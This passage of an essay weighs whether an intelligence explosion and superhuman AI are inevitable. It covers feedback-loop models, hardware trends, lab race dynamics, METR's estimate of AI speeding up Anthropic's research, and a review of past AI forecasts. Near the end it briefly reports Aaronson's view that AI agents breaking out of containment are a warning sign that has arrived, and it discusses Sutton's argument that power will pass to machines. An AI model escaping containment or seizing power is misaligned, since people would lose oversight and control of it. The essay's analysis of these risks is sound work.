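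Faster machines would shorten each generation. In a version of the argument that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985, designers take two years to double the speed of computers. If the designers are themselves programs, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take four years, though physical limits would end the process long before speed became infinite. Faster machines wouldn't help if the gains kept shrinking, however. With r at 0.5, they would reach the limit of 120 sooner but would not exceed it.

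The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose three successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test. The second gain is ten times the first, which looks like an explosion, but on a logarithmic scale the machines score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Chalmers admits this but replies that the argument is interesting only for measures that fit our ordinary sense of who is more intelligent. The pluralists found problems with such measures, so asking what the machines can do is safer.

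### Diminishing returns to self-improvement

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked the feedback argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that much of a person's ability comes from language, books, tools and other people, not just the brain, and that no single human has ever designed anything more intelligent than a human. He accepted that civilisation as a whole improves itself, most clearly through science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and so to more discoveries. But he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers had grown exponentially.

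The point about single brains is weaker against AI, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model. The point about science is harder to answer, but steady progress is enough to pass the human level. In the table, for example, ability doubles after ten generations when r is 1. If Chollet is right, there will be no intelligence explosion, but ordinary research could still produce superhuman AI.

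The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the prediction of long, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is extraordinary and that its defenders have given too little evidence for it. Good ideas usually become harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The slowest part of the process can also stall growth, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

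The chip figures can also support the other side. Over those four decades, the number of components on a chip rose about a millionfold, while the research effort needed to keep the trend going rose 18-fold. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, as it might when the researchers are programs running on them, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty. But researchers, human or not, also have to wait for factories and experiments. So whether r is above or below 1 depends on the details of AI research, and we can't determine it from Good's paragraph or the history of chips.

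Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects this whole line of thought. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "we have no idea how to create such machines", and that AI companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will solve it. He sees this as an idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He is right that "the AI will solve it" is not a design. But an old idea can still be correct, and a feedback loop requires only that current models make the next ones easier to build, which researchers can measure, even if nobody has a plan for the final machine.

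### Computing power and the bitter lesson

Other predictions are based on hardware. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. A retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs used roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec then extrapolated the trend in computer speed to predict when computers would be that fast.

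The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this into a general law. He plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought since about 1900, and found exponential growth across five technologies, from electromechanical tabulators to integrated circuits. The growth continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. Kurzweil concluded that it didn't depend on any particular invention, company or government, which takes him close to the stronger view. He thought that only a totalitarian state could ban such technologies, and that even then the work would continue in secret.

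Faster hardware makes a program more intelligent only if the program can put the extra computation to good use. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning from rewards, argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods can do this, mainly search and learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but the general methods eventually did much better. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' own insights mattered so little. Together with Kurzweil's trend, it suggests that AI will keep improving as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody has a deep new idea.

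Chalmers was unconvinced by hardware extrapolation because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Both sides were partly right. A leading AI chip from 2022 performs about 10^15 simple operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, but that much computing power has not been enough to produce an artificial person. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second would perform about 10^24 in thirty years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 20 times that, and GPT-4 still couldn't do most people's jobs. However, much of the progress since then has come from using more computation for training and for reasoning, as Sutton would have expected.

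The trend of improving chips doesn't show that superhuman AI is inevitable, because the trend will last only as long as companies keep spending billions on new factories in the hope of selling what they make. But falling prices do make AI harder to prevent. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a project that costs $10 billion today will cost about $10 million in twenty years. A ban would then have to cover thousands of companies instead of a handful.

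### Competition between companies and countries

People who think AI development can't be stopped usually argue that if one group stopped, another would continue. Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a country that halted its technological development would soon lose out to military or economic rivals. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. In private notes from 1998, which James Barrat published in his book *Our Final Invention*, Good had come to suspect that "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

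Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or to slow down. The numbers show how good each outcome is, first for lab A and then for lab B.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
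| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

This explains why a lab might race against its own wishes, but it doesn't make the race inevitable. Suppose a government fines any lab that races, lowering its payoff by 2 points. Racing would then bring A 2 if B slows down and 0 if B races, so slowing down would be better in both cases. The argument for racing also depends on the labs believing that a lone racer wins. A lab that expected superhuman AI to kill its makers and everyone else would replace the 4 in the table with a very low number.

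No authority can fine countries, so they have to rely on treaties and inspections, which have a mixed record. Every country has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it has largely worked. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI is far more valuable than the chemicals banned in 1987, which makes cheating more tempting, but the data centres that train leading models are harder to hide than equipment for making biological weapons. Competition is a strong reason to expect that countries won't stop developing superhuman AI on their own, but it doesn't show that they couldn't agree to stop together.

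### Machines as the next stage of evolution

Sutton goes further than his essay on computation. In talks since 2023 and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he has argued that power will inevitably pass from humans to digital intelligence, or to people whom it has augmented. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole.
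2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should be proud of this. He sees it as a transition from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to things that intelligent beings design and therefore understand.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held a similar view. He regards humans as a stepping stone in the universe's progress towards greater complexity. He expects AIs to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, because most of the matter and energy they could use lies beyond Earth. In 2023 he told the Guardian that nobody could stop AI, because countries have different goals and some would refuse to join a moratorium.

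Both men hold the stronger view, but their appeal to evolution supports it less than it seems to. Sutton's first step and Schmidhuber's remark about moratoriums repeat the competition argument, and the ozone agreement shows that countries can sometimes act together without a world government. Sutton's last step assumes that intelligence brings power, which isn't true in general. Human evolution also had no direction that guaranteed a next stage. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without becoming more intelligent. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, and for now an AI model is copied more only if people want to use it.

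Inevitability also would not make the transition good. Death is inevitable, and people still spend a great deal to delay it. If Sutton is right that the transition is coming, that is a reason to prepare for it, but he needs separate reasons to welcome it.

### Who gains from the story

Other critics ask why so many people find the prediction attractive. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy. The promised date of AGI's arrival keeps moving, the term's meaning changes to fit events, and believers see themselves as a group that knows what is really going on. The belief also attracts enormous investment to the companies that spread it.

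James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in Noema magazine in December 2025, that the future of AI depends on political choices and that talk of inevitability hides this. He says that if superintelligence is coming anyway, the only question left is who should manage it, and the companies building it can present themselves as the obvious candidates. Talk of inevitability also shifts attention from what AI is already doing to workers and people under surveillance to what it might do one day.

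A company's financial interest in predicting superhuman AI doesn't show that the prediction is false. Turing and Good had nothing to sell when they predicted that machines would surpass us. But the critics are right that belief in the prediction can help make it come true. An investor who thinks superhuman AI is certain will fund it, and a government that thinks its rival is certain to build it will race to build it first. This is a reason to be suspicious when the people building it use inevitability as an excuse.

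Newport, who talks to people connected with the AI companies, has come to think that sincere belief, rather than cynicism, explains much of the companies' recklessness. He considers the harm "entirely avoidable". He also says that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't stop AI in general, because many successful systems have little to do with large language models.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

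The first direct evidence about the feedback loop came in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR published the findings in November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

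METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen from 1 to only about 1.2 without AI, instead of to 2. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

AI seems to have begun speeding up software developers only recently. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its newer data were too unreliable to show by how much. It had cut participants' pay, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

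The figure of two is uncertain for several reasons. It comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and a ten-point gain near the top may not mean the same as a ten-point gain lower down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that different ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The faster progress may also be due to a new technique. Epoch AI, a research group, had already found faster progress on three of four measures, and it seemed to come from models trained to reason step by step, which improved two to three times as fast as the others.

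Outsiders also can't check much of the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that there were redactions, so its judgment deserves some trust.

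Even if the figure is right, we can't tell from it whether an explosion is under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration may not compound. As the toy model shows, gains that will soon shrink can look almost the same at first as gains that will grow.

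*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. As an invented example of why each stage matters, suppose a 1% better model supplies 3% more labour, each 1% of labour adds 0.5% to the total effort because experiments also need computing power, and each 1% of effort makes the next model 0.6% better. Multiplying these gives 0.9, so a first gain of 10% leads to gains of 9%, 8.1% and so on, and progress levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level. If each 1% of labour adds 0.6% to the total effort instead, the product is 1.08 and the gains keep growing.

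Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind much less about the second. Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against economists who expected an immediate bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". That seems right, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

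Newport's objection has lost some of its force, because AI is measurably helping to build better AI. He may still be right that more technical innovations are needed, but it is unclear how many of them AI will find. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, takes a much darker view of METR's findings than Davidson does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he says he thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away. But he doesn't think it is inevitable either, since governments could stop the labs or "the labs could choose to stop".

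### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the text in his newsletter. The signatories wrote that AI might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

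Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for the slowdown to begin. In terms of the game, they wanted somebody to make the fine possible. A separate open letter in 2025 had already gone further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety reported that it had over 50,000 signatures.

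Governments can already delay AI to some extent. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged it similarly capable. These measures affected who could use finished models but didn't stop the companies from developing new ones.

Dario Amodei's position falls between the two kinds of inevitability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. But he writes that the risks depend heavily on what builders and governments choose to do, and that the companies need to slow down. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the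 next one.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). He calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

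The six-week delay may have made very little difference. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses a mathematical model of AI research. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer pause, but it makes sense that delaying one step would set a company back by much less than the length of the delay.

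They are also poor evidence that superhuman AI is inevitable, because Anthropic never tried to stop its research. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

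## Researchers' predictions and how they fared

Lifland measured the effect of a slowdown in days and months, which makes sense only if superhuman AI is close. Earlier researchers also expected machines to match or surpass people soon. Researchers have been predicting dates for this since 1950, and several of those dates have passed.

Each of these forecasts can be instructive, but a few memorable ones can't show how reliable forecasters are in general. In the table, "open" means that the deadline hasn't passed and people don't agree that the event has happened.

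| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of questions, an average questioner will have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person | About 2000 | Missed, but programs reached this standard in the 2020s |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | More probably than not, people will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
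| Herbert Simon, economist and AI pioneer, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer at MIT, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years | 1978 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years | 2038 | Open |
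| Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist, 1993 | The "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years | 2023 | Hard to judge |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers as powerful as the brain in the 2020s | 2029 | Met, by Moravec's estimate of the brain |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Met for short tests, open for long ones |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | The "Singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities | 2045 | Open |
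| Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2007 | History will converge on an "Omega point" | About 2040 | Open |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Richard Sutton, 2010s | A 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040 | 2040 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI that surpasses people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
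| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI will take at least a decade, and probably much longer | 2034 at the earliest | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Open |

All the deadlines before 2020 passed without the predicted machine. Predictions with later deadlines are harder to judge, partly because the forecasters were describing different machines.

### Turing's two forecasts

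In the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 1950 Turing predicted computers that could store about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. By 2000 an ordinary home computer's hard disk could hold far more than that, but software had advanced less than he expected, and no program came close to passing the test.

Programs passed Turing's test about 25 years later than he predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which the questioner talked to a person and a program at the same time. Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character, well above Turing's threshold of 30%. That threshold was never very demanding, since questioners in the same experiment picked ELIZA, a simple program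 from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Turing didn't think that passing such a short test would make a machine as intelligent as a person. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him how long it would be before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Turing said at least a hundred years. People who cite 2000 as his date for human-level AI overlook this second forecast, which now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

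### Simon, Minsky and the Dartmouth proposal

Simon's forecast failed most clearly, because "any work" includes nursing, plumbing and writing novels. Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) dates it to 1960, and the book did reprint essays from about then. The earlier date would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980, so the forecast failed either way. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

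The most extreme forecast may not be genuine. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A few months later it would be a genius, and soon after that its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Nobody disputes that Minsky predicted in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but that prediction was also wrong.

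*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College to examine why such capable people were so wrong. The proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. Minsky and Shannon were among the workshop's four organisers, who expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves.

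Armstrong and colleagues argue that the plan, though it now looks absurd, would have been the most reliable estimate available. The organisers had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and making it more complicated. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, seemed unlikely to be much harder. Researchers hadn't yet discovered that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and walking, can be harder for computers than tasks people find difficult. The one warning sign was that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who thought it could be intelligent had to assume that the brain wasted most of its capacity.

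### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec and Kurzweil used trends in computing power, which turned out to be easier to predict than intelligence. Forecasts of this kind are only as accurate as their estimates of the brain's speed. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^14 instructions a second. A graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly that many simple operations a second, so cheap machines reached his target in the 2020s. Kurzweil used nearly the same trend, but his estimate of the brain's speed was 200 times Moravec's. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019, but such a computer then had about a thousandth of the power he required.

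Moravec's predictions about robots were less accurate. In 1999 he expected that by 2010 general-purpose robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robots that vacuum were on sale by then, but they did little else.

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains many smaller predictions for 2009 that allow a check of his record. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true". Another 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had judged 102 of 108 predictions correct, and later 127 of 147.

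A score of 42% is quite good if the predictions were specific, and Armstrong and colleagues thought many were. They were less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and suggested trusting his trend lines more than his judgment. The test covered only ten years and mostly concerned how people would use computers, so it is weak evidence about his predictions for 2029 and even weaker evidence about those for 2045.

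Schmidhuber arrived at his date of about 2040 by listing important events in history. He found that the gap between them kept halving, so the sequence would run out at about that date. This pattern may arise because people remember more events from recent times, which makes nearly any list of important events seem to speed up towards the present. Schmidhuber himself raised this possibility. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, add that one has to read his paper carefully to work out what would count as an Omega point.

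### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known systematic attempt to study forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something like it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave even odds. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or partial AI, he used that date unadjusted.

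Forecasts of when AI would arrive varied widely. They often differed by fifty years, and the standard deviation was 26 years even without the forecasts for dates after 2100. If experts had known when AI would arrive, their answers should have been closer together.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death was wrong, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts that could be checked predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. There was some support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since roughly a third of the forecasts were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

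Armstrong and Sotala's most famous conclusion, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread its "expert authority" column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, as a list of experts. Several people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Darrach, the journalist who had quoted Minsky, was counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter was not. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that they had made an error.

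Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by occupation.

| Group | Forecasts of AI in 10 to 25 years | Forecasts of AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions now look quite different from each other, though Grace published Armstrong's warning that the data are incredibly sparse. The difference doesn't show that any group was more accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still repeated the original claim nine years after it was corrected.

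The twenty-year pattern remains after the correction, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also cautions that it comes from a limited dataset. The pattern is easy to overinterpret, because someone who always says that AI is twenty years away will be wrong every year until twenty years before it arrives, and then will be right without having learned anything. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, for example, a prediction of "twenty years" will have been wrong in 1970 and right in 2010. Only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed when the study came out, so it was too early to tell how accurate most of them would be.

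### Which forecasts people remember

The famous forecasts are also a biased sample. Suppose that in 1970 five out of a hundred researchers expected human-level AI within ten years and the rest expected it much later or never. Journalists would have quoted the five. A historian who later relied on the newspapers would find five forecasts, all wrong, and might wrongly conclude that AI researchers in general were far too optimistic.

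In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, and a quarter of them put adult human-level intelligence more than fifty years away, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their forecasts seem to be mostly forgotten, while the line attributed to Minsky appears in many histories of AI.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a related problem, which is that people who think AI is many decades off often have no reason to say so, and their views go unrecorded. Optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes the recorded forecasts too early by on the order of decades, mainly because AGI researchers give much earlier dates than other AI researchers. The suspicion is reasonable, but the size of the correction is uncertain,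 since AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they are temperamentally optimistic or because they have thought harder about the question.

Two recent attempts to mark forecasts show how much depends on the sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better within five years. (Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.)

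Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, got nearly the opposite result in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He looked at about 18 months of numerical forecasts, many of them from a panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Todd had been more optimistic than most, predicting that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026. It solved 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026.

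On most questions, the public and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts predicted somewhat slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies generally predicted faster progress than occurred, and not by much. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen months.

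The results don't really conflict. A list of the most prominent predictions will include many from company heads and celebrities who gain from bold claims, whereas the panel answered set questions about specific measurements. The panel's errors are therefore better evidence about forecasters in general. But they concern test scores and revenue over a year or two, and someone could have predicted both well and still be decades wrong about human-level AI. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, so they did not underestimate the pace of every change.

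### Where sceptics went wrong

Hubert Dreyfus was the most successful early sceptic. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, as it did. He also identified the reasons, pointing out how much language depends on context and how much of human perception is unconscious. Armstrong and colleagues find this remarkable for someone with no particular expertise in computing. But Dreyfus also thought that computers might be close to their limits. He wrote that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and two years later he lost to a chess program.

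LeCun has made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, because he believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His wider view, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, could still be right.

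The sceptics' predictions have fared worse in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict how quickly AI would advance in the subject, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd, who is not a sceptic, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

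A week later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that in about 2006 he and other sceptical computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems, and said that would be the time to panic. He now thinks the signs have arrived. He writes that, by any fair accounting, he was wrong about what the greatest challenge of our lifetimes would be, and the people he had doubted were right.

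Aaronson deserves credit for keeping to a test he had accepted before he knew the result. He complains about people who dismiss each new achievement and name another that would really impress them, then dismiss that one too when it happens. However, the test was for when to take superintelligence seriously. Passing it doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive by any particular year, and Aaronson says there is still enormous uncertainty about what comes next.

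### Dates that stayed put and dates that moved

Legg's forecast is the best counterexample to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He kept the middle date for well over a decade, so the time remaining shrank from 17 years to about two. If human-level AI arrives around 2028, he will have been right 17 years ahead, when most forecasters do little better than guess. But the 2011 forecast gave only even odds for 2028, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if AI failed to arrive by then.

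Hinton and Bengio both shortened their predictions in 2023. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May he cut this to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence". Bengio had been thinking in terms of decades or even centuries, and settled on the same range. That range begins in 2028, so it is too early to judge either prediction. A range this wide is hard to get wrong, though it excludes the most excited forecasts of 2026 and any date after 2043.

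Hassabis said in March 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he cut this to two to three years in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few people would pass this test, so it is much harder than his definition suggests.

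LeCun is the leading dissenter, but his predicted dates have been closer to the others' than his tone suggests. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Sam Altman had recently written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and LeCun said he and Altman didn't disagree, except that he thought it could easily take much longer.

### The forecasts of November 2026

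METR's report on Anthropic led many forecasters to bring their dates forward, including the AI Futures Project five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely on them alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though he required a machine to be *vastly* better.

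This was a large change from August, when even the most bullish of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group calculates from METR's findings that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Using its own models, the group had estimated a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their new dates. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's data about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group says it published in a hurry and may have made mistakes, but doubts these would change the main conclusions.

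The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It is good to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months shouldn't be read as precise to the month.

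Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group went slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also suspects many people were belatedly catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, the November changes reflect people's delay in paying attention more than the speed of AI progress.

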